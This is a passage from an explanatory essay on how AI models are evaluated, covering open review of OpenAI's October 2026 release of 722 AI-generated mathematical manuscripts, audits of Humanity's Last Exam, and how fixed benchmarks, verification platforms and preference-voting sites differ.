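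Some people will also object to training a company's product for free. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that when the site made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, some users deleted their answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data, and the site banned them. A similar dispute would seriously harm a platform that depends on a few hundred experts. The platform should tell reviewers before they start who may train on their comments. It could also charge developers for access and spend the money on reviews.

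### Real names, disclosure, limits and moderators

Requiring real names, as MathHelm does, makes fake accounts harder to create and ties each verdict to the reviewer's reputation. It also discourages people with something to lose, such as a graduate student who may not want to tell a famous professor, or a company that might offer a job, that a proof is wrong. A strict real-name rule would have excluded KoishiChan, who tracked down earlier solutions to Erdős problems under a pseudonym. Many platforms would do better to check a reviewer's identity privately and let the reviewer publish under a lasting pseudonym.

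Disclosing conflicts of interest is even more important when reviewers use pseudonyms. A reviewer could state any employment, payment or shares connecting them to the developer or one of its competitors. This takes a minute and doesn't exclude anyone, which matters in fields where many of the people who understand the answers have worked with an AI company. Disclosure alone won't remove the bias, so the platform could also require at least one acceptance from somebody without such a connection before changing a model's score. In a very small field, that may mean a long wait.

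Rate limits suit submissions better than reviews. On Arena, a limit near the typical visitor's number of votes would inconvenience few people and force an attacker to use many accounts. On a verification platform, however, a few enthusiasts may write most of the reviews, and such a limit would stop them. Limits on submissions should apply to each developer, not each account, so that a company can't get around them by registering more employees.

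Moderators have to enforce these rules, remove fake reviews and decide when to reopen a verdict. Unlike a voting limit, they can take context into account, but moderating takes up scarce expert time that is also needed for reviewing, and moderators' mistakes can drive good reviewers away. Moderators also need to know that the platform will support them. Stack Exchange lost the cooperation of experienced volunteers when it told them to stop removing bad AI answers.

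## Open review of the mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone could read them. They were a much harder test of open review than UQ had been. UQ's reviewers had sometimes rejected an answer after a glance at its references, but some of these manuscripts dealt with famous problems, and one ran to 199 pages.

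### What OpenAI posted

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups by problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company reported progress on roughly 9%. The percentage is approximate because some groups cover more than one problem, such as the group on both the Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures.

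Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated in *On mass-produced math* that, of the 372 problems OpenAI presented, 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. When a reviewer confirms a proof of a special case, the original problem remains open.

About 42% of the problems (156) came with a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the other 216, readers had to rely on the written argument, and OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If these problems have the average number of manuscripts each, there are about 420 manuscripts to check. A specialist reading one a week would need more than eight years. A hundred volunteers could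 finish in about a month, but each would have to know the right field and be willing to start.

One 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before this, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The statement of its Lean proof is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can check the statement in minutes. Someone outside OpenAI repeated the computer check within days. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies the zeta function part of the result, but the manuscript also covers a family of related functions.

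The other result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The manuscript has only 62 pages, but it relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. To vouch for the answer, a reviewer would have to check all three results.

Some readers began by making guides that save reviewers time but don't judge whether the proofs are correct. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, arranges 103 of the groups by subject and puts a badge on those with a Lean formalization. A badge applies to a whole group, so it doesn't show whether every paper in the group has a formal proof. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 groups for new lemmas and proof techniques, and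 recorded each result's formalization status and dependencies. Xie left the validity of the techniques for later study.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than a day after posting them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. One of the three is about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a test case for the Hodge conjecture.

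A sign error can do this much damage because constructions often need some quantity to be positive. In an invented example, a paper describes a shape and calculates its area as 5 − 3 = 2, but the correct calculation is 3 − 5 = −2. No shape has a negative area, so this one doesn't exist. If a second paper starts from the same shape, its argument also fails, even if all its later steps are right.

A reviewer could therefore have read a dependent manuscript closely, found no error in its own reasoning and marked it correct, when an accurate verdict would have been "correct if the construction exists". UQ's form has no such option and rarely needs one, because most of its answers stand alone. When papers build on each other, a platform should record which results each paper uses and reopen the dependent verdicts if one of those results fails.

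The risk of error grows quickly with the number of papers in a chain. If each of three papers has a 95% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are right is 86%. At 90% each, it is 73%. The Hilbert result depends on such a chain. Four papers in the release cite and depend on the zeta function result, but a computer has checked that result.

Reviewers should therefore start with the papers that others rely on. Finding the sign error determined the outcome for three manuscripts at once. If reviewers choose by personal interest, they may all read the most famous result and leave the obscure lemma it depends on unread.

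The withdrawals count as a success for open review only if an outside reader found the error, because a company can also find mistakes with its own checks after publication. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, so other people can avoid the same mistake or try to fix it.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the company would correct errors promptly and withdraw any paper it couldn't repair. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

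### What the early corrections say about the error rate

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. This is a minimum for the share with problems, because it counts only those that someone found and OpenAI acted on within a day, when hardly anyone could have read a long proof. The three withdrawals also came from one mistake, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence about how often the model is wrong.

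*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes how OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing mathematical papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that reported progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so all eleven preprints would have passed a yes-or-no review of their theorems but failed one of the submitted text.

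If the eleven preprints were a random sample, at least 76% of similar preprints would contain a nontrivial mistake, at the 95% confidence level. By the same reasoning, even if all eleven main conclusions were correct, up to 24% of the main conclusions in similar preprints could be false. But the sample probably wasn't random, since papers on central problems tend to be longer and harder than most.

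A second case in the same account shows that repeated checking can add little when the checkers are alike. Q. Tang wrote an AI-assisted proof that two mathematical constructions, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three more reviews by Codex and ChatGPT, also an OpenAI product, found nothing, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

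### What mathematicians had asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, published its recommendations. The group had asked mathematicians what responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. The survey described a situation in which OpenAI had announced that it had many results but had given no details. According to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a clear plurality of respondents supported the recommendations.

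The group begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue anyway, and it depends on whether anyone understands the proof. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, it should go through the usual steps of a preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the company should provide much more information and help pay for the work of understanding it.

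*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement of the release, says that OpenAI consulted the group and drew on its advice. The release only partly met some of the recommendations.

| Advisory Group's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers, a record of changes and preferably comments | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
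| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result | Described an internal model, published prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and gave average computing use |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly how far each one has got | Supplied complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the problems and promised to add more |
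| Explain how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Published the total number attempted, about 4,000 |
| Search the literature for related ideas, cite them and write each proof in a conventional style | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Support human understanding, with independent non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

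The group had asked about problems of comparable difficulty, but the total of 4,000 gives only an overall success rate. For example, if the model had made progress on 300 of 1,000 modest problems and 72 of 3,000 famous ones, its overall rate would be 9%, but its rate would be 30% on the modest problems and about 2% on the famous ones. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without knowing how OpenAI chose the problems in each case, nobody can tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

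Average computing use has a similar weakness, because it is a poor guide to the result that drew the most attention, the one on the zeta function. OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI says that the zeta function result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume that it took far more computing.

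The prompts help show how much the model did by itself, since a prompt might contain only the problem or might also suggest an approach that a mathematician thinks will work. Readers can see the prompts for ten of the proofs. For the rest, they have to rely on OpenAI's account, because checking the mathematics doesn't show how much help the model had.

The choice of repository affects who controls the record of mistakes. OpenAI's arrangement worked in this instance because its history file let outsiders see the withdrawals and the reasons for them. But the developer still decides when to accept a correction to its own paper and how to describe it. On an independent site, a critic could post an objection beside the paper without waiting for the developer to agree.

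### ProofForum and MathHelm

Reviewers could post such objections on two forums. Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, introduced ProofForum on 22 September, two weeks before the release. MathHelm's founders introduced their forum on 13 November, five weeks after the release. The forums ask reviewers for different things.

Trombetti wants checking to count as a visible mathematical contribution. He compares ProofForum to GitHub, where a project's history shows who changed what. One person may choose the problem and guide the AI, another may spend several days finding and repairing a gap, and a third may turn the result into a readable proof. An ordinary author list either names all three without showing what each did or leaves some of them out. Trombetti suggests recording each role separately and thinks the roles may not deserve the same kind of credit. As with other rewards for reviewers,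 how well this works depends on whether people who hire mathematicians come to value it.

He also hopes to reduce duplicated work. Several research groups may pay for AI systems to work on the same problem and reach essentially the same argument. If they posted their attempts, including the failures, the next group could check them before spending its own money. OpenAI's release would have been more useful in this respect if it had included the failed arguments for the other 3,600 or so problems, which might have shown others which approaches to avoid.

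The October release led directly to the creation of MathHelm. Its founders write that they found the collection intimidating, that many papers didn't follow the usual conventions and that they couldn't quickly assess most of the arguments alone. They wanted to talk to colleagues but hesitated to speak before they were confident in their judgment. Useful comments were already appearing online, but they were scattered and easy to miss.

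The forum's rules follow from this experience. Members can comment on a paper's correctness, readability, originality or main ideas, and can upload their own notes. The founders stress that "mathematicians have no obligation to check AI-generated papers". MathHelm is a non-profit, takes no position for or against AI, and covers other AI-generated papers as well as the 722.

Accepting comments on a single step is a sensible way to review long proofs, because more people can spare an hour than a month. It may also offset a drawback of requiring real names, since a misguided question is less embarrassing than a wrong verdict. But small comments don't add up to a verdict on the whole proof. Ten readers could cover nearly all of the 62-page Hilbert manuscript by checking six pages each, but someone would still have to record which pages they had checked and make sure that the parts fit together.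 Without such a record, readers couldn't tell whether a lack of complaints meant that people had found no errors or that nobody had looked.

MathHelm also forbids any organisation to use its content to train AI models. This removes one reason for experts to stay away, but it rules out using their comments to improve validators, as UQ's team hopes to do. A forum may also struggle to detect companies that ignore the rule.

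Both introductions date from around the forums' launch, so they describe how reviewing should work rather than how much has been done. Better measures of success than the number of members would be the share of the 372 groups with at least one substantive comment, the share that a specialist has read in full, and the number of errors that commenters found before OpenAI did.

### A refusal to review and a $15 million programme

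The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect mathematics from AI, said in a statement the day after the release that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". According to 金融界, the association also called the posting of more than 700 documents at once a show of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement.

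The complaint that OpenAI did not ask is weaker than it first seems, because mathematicians publish open problems in the hope that somebody will solve them. It is much stronger as a complaint about how the burden was shared. At an estimated $100 to $1,000 per result, the computing for all 372 results cost OpenAI between about $37,000 and $372,000. Other people then had to find the errors, trace the earlier ideas and work out what the proofs meant.

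A boycott would be a serious problem for open review, which can't compel anyone to take part. If the leading specialists on a problem refuse to review an answer, the remaining reviewers may know less about it or have closer ties to OpenAI. MathHelm's founders avoid the conflict by telling mathematicians that they owe nothing, which may persuade some sceptics to comment on a paper without feeling that they are working for the company.

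On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million set of initiatives with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. OpenAI pledged $5 million, according to Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026), which presents the pledge as a response to the backlash.

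Using a foundation fits one of the Advisory Group's main principles, that the companies should pay for human understanding but not direct it. The group wanted existing non-profits with established grant procedures to decide which efforts to support. A company that chose the projects itself could pay people to explain its successes while its doubtful results went unread.

At $100 an hour, $15 million would pay for 150,000 hours of checking, or about 208 hours for each of the 722 manuscripts, which is more than five weeks of full-time work. The programme has a broader purpose than reviewing one release, so the amount spent on these manuscripts will be far smaller. Even so, the shortage of qualified reviewers is probably a tighter limit than money. For some manuscripts, only a few people in the world may be able to judge the proof quickly, and they already have jobs. A grant can free them from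 teaching for a term, but it can't increase the number of such experts before the next release.

Funding also doesn't address the association's main objection, which is about what mathematics is for. A company's offer to pay mathematicians to read its model's proofs won't persuade those who think people should find the proofs themselves.

### Five experts and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's next major result got a different kind of review. On 26 October the company released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November.

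A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026), the committee's account, also criticises OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The committee treated credit as separate from correctness, so a count of verified proofs would include this one without recording the criticism.

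The criticism came a month after the Advisory Group asked AI companies to search the literature for related ideas before a release and to cite them even if the model had found them independently. A Lean proof couldn't settle who deserved credit, as with the Navier–Stokes result.

A panel has a great advantage over a forum because it finishes its review. Five people have agreed to read one result and give a verdict, so the result won't sit unread while everyone waits for someone else to start. Readers also know who the experts are and can judge whether they cover the necessary fields, whereas ten comments on a forum may all be about the introduction.

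Panels take a lot of experts' time. Giving each of the 372 groups a panel of five would mean filling 1,860 places, and covering only the 216 groups without a complete Lean proof would still mean filling 1,080. Many of the panels would need the same few specialists. Panels are therefore likely to review the most famous results, and their acceptance rate will be weak evidence about the other manuscripts. A developer that chooses which results go to a panel can also pick the ones it trusts most.

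A panel of five can also miss an earlier paper that someone else would remember. On Bloom's site, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had already settled Problem 333. An open forum is especially good at this kind of correction because the person who knows the paper needn't be an expert on the whole proof, and nobody has to identify them in advance. A panel could post a draft of its report, including the list of earlier work, for public comment for a few weeks before it gives a verdict.

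## How a running evaluation differs from a fixed benchmark

A committee can spend weeks checking one proof, but a developer who has just trained a model wants to know within days whether it beats the last one. Developers still mostly use fixed benchmarks for this. The table compares a typical fixed benchmark with a verification platform such as UQ, where evaluation continues as answers and reviews arrive.

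| Property | Fixed benchmark | Verification platform |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | An answer key written beforehand | Expert verdicts on each answer, or a proof checker |
| Speed | Hours or days | Months, and some answers never get a verdict |
| Cost per verdict | Almost nothing once the key exists | Minutes to weeks of an expert's time |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the questions and the key can rerun it | A second reviewer may reach a different verdict |
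| Comparability between models | Good, if all models have the same tools and number of attempts | Poor, unless reviewers cover every model's answers equally |
| Exposure to training data | Questions and answers can both leak | No answer can leak until somebody finds one |
| Saturation | Scores near the maximum no longer separate models | Operators can replace solved questions |
| Value of a solved item | Only the measurement | Somebody gets an answer they wanted |

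Most of these differences follow from the first row. An answer key is expensive to write, but it can be used to test any number of models. Suppose specialists spend two hours on each of 2,500 questions, at $100 an hour. The key costs $500,000, which comes to $2 per verdict after 100 models have been tested. On a verification platform, an hour of review still costs $100 for the hundredth model.

When answers take little effort to mark, testers can also run the same model many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently over repeated runs and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. UQ can't measure this kind of reliability,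 because every extra attempt would need another review.

A fixed set also allows comparisons question by question. The Stanford AIMS Lab compares the results of 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), so readers can see whether two models with similar scores fail the same questions. It has results for only 39% of the possible model-question pairs, but filling a gap takes one run of the model, if the developer still offers it. Identical questions don't guarantee a fair comparison, though. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, the official ranking leaves out models that use tools, causing such widespread confusion that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong top score.

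A published answer key can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then only reflect memorized answers. Some answers are also easy to look up. Scale AI, the data company that built HLE with the Center for AI Safety, used AI search tools to find such questions, removed them and replaced some from a backup pool. UQ's questions have no known answers to memorize until somebody solves them. After that, the verified answers are also public, and a later model may repeat them.

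### How mistakes in marking affect a score

Answer keys and expert reviewers both make mistakes, but these distort scores in different ways. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a simpler version of the formula for the verified count, with no validator and every answer reviewed. Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are right. If markers accept a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, the share they accept overall is

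r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose s is 90% and α is 5%. A model that is right half the time scores 47.5%, which is close to its true rate. A model that is right 2% of the time scores 6.7%, and one that is right 4% of the time scores 8.4%. The last model is right twice as often as the one before it but scores only a quarter higher, because most of the credit in both scores is for wrong answers. Models get very few open problems right, so this distortion matters much more on a verification platform than on an exam where they get about half the answers right.

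The same formula can be turned round to correct a score:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

For the 6.7% score, this recovers the true 2%. However, the operators have to know how often reviewers go wrong. If they think α is 4% when it is 5%, the corrected figure is 3.1%, which is more than 50% too high.

Errors in an answer key mostly lower all the models' scores, but often leave the models in the same order. A model that gives the right answer loses the point, and one that gives a wrong answer is unlikely to match the key's error.

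### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has had enough audits to show how large these errors can be. Its organisers collected questions that leading models of the time couldn't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that reviewers didn't have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by published research. FutureHouse gave a margin of ±3.7 percentage points.

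One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid and that papers on the subject exclude it from terrestrial matter. FutureHouse blamed the organisers' requirement that writers find questions models got wrong, because a question with a wrong official answer easily meets it.

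Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. Their audits of 300 questions had put expert disagreement with the exam at 15.4%. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions put it at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for combining verdicts, which verification platforms also have to choose.

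In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (February 2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside specialists, their own experts and several AI models.

| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Corrected, then confirmed | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

One corrected question concerned a method in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often pieces are accepted if the same model fills both roles. The answer key gave less than 100%, because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. But the question was about the method itself, and in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

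The table's 27% understates how much of HLE was usable, because many corrections changed only the explanation, which a marking program never reads. Zhai and colleagues also report scores for the text-only questions whose wording or answer they changed, which allow an estimate of how common the serious faults were. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those questions and 10 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up about 26% of the text-only set. The figures for four other models give the same percentage.

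The corrections raised every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2%, GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3% and Grok 4.1 from 19.9% to 29.0%. The seven models in the published results stayed in the same order, except that a tie for fourth place disappeared. But on the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, so a faulty answer key can change a ranking when it affects enough of the test.

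The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues looked for doubtful questions partly by comparing the answer key with strong models' answers. This can reveal an error in the key when the models answer differently, but not when they make the same mistake. Several of the researchers are also on the Alibaba team that develops Qwen, one of the models tested. But experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues published their changes so others can check them.

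Some subjects were much harder to audit than others. Among the mathematics questions that weren't confirmed at the first stage, the auditors could show that 37% had wrong answers. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't determine whether two thirds to three quarters of the answers were correct. Writing an answer key beforehand doesn't make a historical claim easy to check, since the person who writes the key has to check it too.

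HLE isn't unusual in having errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had long used to test image recognition. A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked them, which led to an estimate that 6% of all the labels were wrong. Experts then checked a sample of the 89% of images that the program hadn't flagged and found that about 16% of the sample had wrong labels too, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. The first estimate was too low because people had checked only the flagged labels, a problem called verification bias that also affects many medical studies.

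Scale AI offered the public bounties for major errors in HLE, paid to the first person to report each one. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* says that HLE's organisers later launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update with new questions and in response to feedback. So a fixed benchmark may also need an open community of expert reviewers. HLE's reviewers have to get 2,500 answers right once, whereas UQ's have to judge new answers from every model.

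### Used-up tests and their replacements

When HLE was released in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 led with 9.1%. Within weeks, OpenAI's Deep Research had reached 26.6%, a jump that Nie and colleagues cite as a reason for building UQ. On Scale AI's ranking of 1 May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 46.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 44.3%. Developers have since released much stronger models.

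If about a quarter of the questions have a faulty statement or answer, a model that knew everything might score only about 75%. The leader in May, which scored 46%, would then already have had about 60% of the available points, and less room to improve than its score suggests.

Some testers replace parts of a test as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, combines several benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because models had become too good at it. The company had "deliberately held back updates" during several big model launches to keep the index stable, but decided that the field was moving too fast to wait for its next full version.

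That version was out by late October. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE among 14 legacy tests, some of which are older editions of benchmarks still in use. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge, replaces it in the index. Five of the index's nine current tests are private, and together they account for 60% of the weight.

Private questions are much less likely to leak into training data, and developers can't tune a model to them as easily. But outsiders can't audit them. FutureHouse found the errors in HLE because it could read the questions and answers. A private test with the same error rate might go uncorrected for years. A reasonable compromise is to let a few independent specialists check the answer key under an agreement not to share it.

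Replacing questions also makes scores from different editions hard to compare. If a model scores 60 on one edition of an index and its successor scores 55 on the next, the successor may still be better. The tester can run both models on both editions, if the older model is still available, or carry some old questions over to the new edition. UQ plans to label its editions to help with this problem, but rerunning an old edition would take a lot of work because experts would have to judge all the new answers.

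### Can a fixed test be both hard and realistic?

Nie and colleagues argue that a fixed test can't easily be both difficult and realistic. When exam writers make questions harder, they move away from what people actually want to know. Tests made from users' own questions stay close to real needs, but most of those questions are fairly easy and common. Unsolved questions are both difficult and realistic, since people wanted the answers and couldn't find them.

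HLE supports half of this argument, since the oganesson question was hard for models and of no practical use to a chemist. Later tests weaken the argument. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests professional work in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. The best model scored only 12% when the test was released in November 2026. To make the tasks representative, the team commissioned 206 of them with help from 14 specialised data companies (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

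A low top score doesn't prove that a test is good, since errors in the answer key also kept HLE's scores down. But GDPx and similar tests suggest that the problem is largely a matter of money and effort. Artificial Analysis has industry experts build projects representing several weeks of office work, with thousands of source files. These projects have no single correct answer, so its graders check results against lists of requirements and compare them in pairs. These tests are more realistic partly because they give up the simple answer key that made fixed benchmarks cheap and easy to repeat.

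UQ's side of the argument is also open to objection, because a question that people really ask isn't automatically a valid measure of AI ability. Somebody wants the answer, but that doesn't establish what a correct answer would reveal about the model. UQ's comic-book question may measure search, while its question about dividing the plane measures mathematical invention.

Kelly and colleagues' results show that success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones for models, whereas a student who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph. Some models make mistakes on elementary tasks even though they belong to the same generation as systems that have settled famous problems. Researchers would therefore need evidence that models with more verified answers also do better on other work before treating UQ's score as a measure of general ability. Only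 ten questions have been solved, which is too few to test this yet.

The objection doesn't affect UQ's other purpose, which is to produce useful answers. Nie and colleagues point out that a correct answer is still valuable to the person who asked, even if someone had already solved the question elsewhere. A librarian who learns who printed her pamphlet can use the answer even if it doesn't help predict the model's performance. UQ is therefore easier to defend as a record of useful work than as a test of models.

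### How votes become a ranking

Preference voting sites lie between the two forms. Like a verification platform, they keep running and need no key, but each judgment takes minutes. Most of them rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The chance that visitors prefer model A's answer to model B's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

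A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A wins 75% of its votes against B, or odds of 3 to 1, and B wins 60% against C, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time, even if no visitor has compared them. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, A is about 191 points above B, and B is about 70 above C.

SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for questions about scientific research. A researcher submits a question, and the site retrieves 30 relevant passages and abstracts from scientific papers. It gives them to two models chosen at random, and each writes an answer with citations. The researcher then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. Because both models write from the same sources, the vote compares how well they use the literature rather than how well they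 search it.

By January 2026 the site had 47 models and 20,832 votes. Spread evenly, that is about 19 votes for each of the 1,081 possible pairs, far too few to compare two models directly. The Bradley–Terry model makes up for this by using each model's votes against all the others, about 890 per model on average. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 models ranked highest.

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep appearance from deciding the votes. They told models to write plain text, because bold type and bullet points can sway readers, and then used a second AI model to tidy the formatting. They also added a term to the formula for features such as length, to estimate how much of a model's success comes from style.

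They then tested whether AI judges could replace the voters. Each judge was given a question and two answers, and had to pick the answer that the researcher had preferred. The best judge, o3, was right 65.1% of the time, while random guessing would get 50%. This is close to the 60% that the best model achieved on Baig and colleagues' safety proposals. Neither figure is high enough for an AI judge to replace a single expert, though errors that don't favour any model would partly cancel out over thousands of votes.

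### Preferring an answer and verifying it

Votes can't measure how often a model is right. The top-ranked model might be right 90% of the time or 10%. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between models' strengths, so adding the same number to every strength changes none of its predictions. If every model on the site became equally worse, the ranking could stay the same.

SciArena's "both bad" option supplies some of the missing information. Researchers chose it 587 times, in just under 3% of votes. The rate may be low because nearly all the answers were good or because few voters opened the cited papers to check, and the votes alone can't show which.

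A voter can also have a good reason for choosing an answer that is false. On UQ, o3-pro's answer about the 1970s science fiction novel contained invented details, which a reader later found, but it would probably have won a vote against a reply in which a model admitted it could not answer. Voting sites rarely give anyone a reason to check such details, and organised false votes can also distort their rankings.

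But many useful questions have no single correct answer to verify. Two explanations of how vaccines work may both be accurate, and the better one is the one readers understand. For such questions, a vote directly measures what matters, and a panel of specialists might choose worse because they no longer remember what confuses beginners.

### Which form suits which decision

A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs results within days, from the same questions under the same conditions. A fixed benchmark is the obvious choice, preferably one with private questions and an answer key that outsiders have audited. The developer should also check individual questions before trusting a small difference in scores, because a few errors in the answer key can cause it.

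An official deciding whether a model is safe to release can't wait ten months for results. A mistake in the answer key could do more harm here, so it is worth paying specialists to recheck each question that affects the decision. Repeated runs also matter because a model that behaves dangerously once in a hundred attempts may pass a single test.

A company buying an AI assistant for its staff will probably learn more from testing models on a hundred of its own past tasks than from any public ranking. If the tasks have right answers, the company can mark the models' answers. If the staff mostly need clear letters and summaries, they can compare drafts from two models, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one.

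For a mathematician who wants to know whether AI can contribute to an unsolved problem, votes and exams are much less useful than a verification platform, which at least shows what models have tried and where experts found errors. The mathematician should read the reviews of the questions closest to that problem and ignore the overall ranking, which depends heavily on which answers experts have reviewed so far.

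Someone tracking progress over several years needs a test that keeps some of its old questions in each new edition. A list of open problems can supplement the test with dated examples of new AI achievements. A rise from 40% to 48% on HLE could come from a better model or a corrected answer key, but a checked solution to a problem that specialists had worked on for decades is evidence of a new result regardless of the key.
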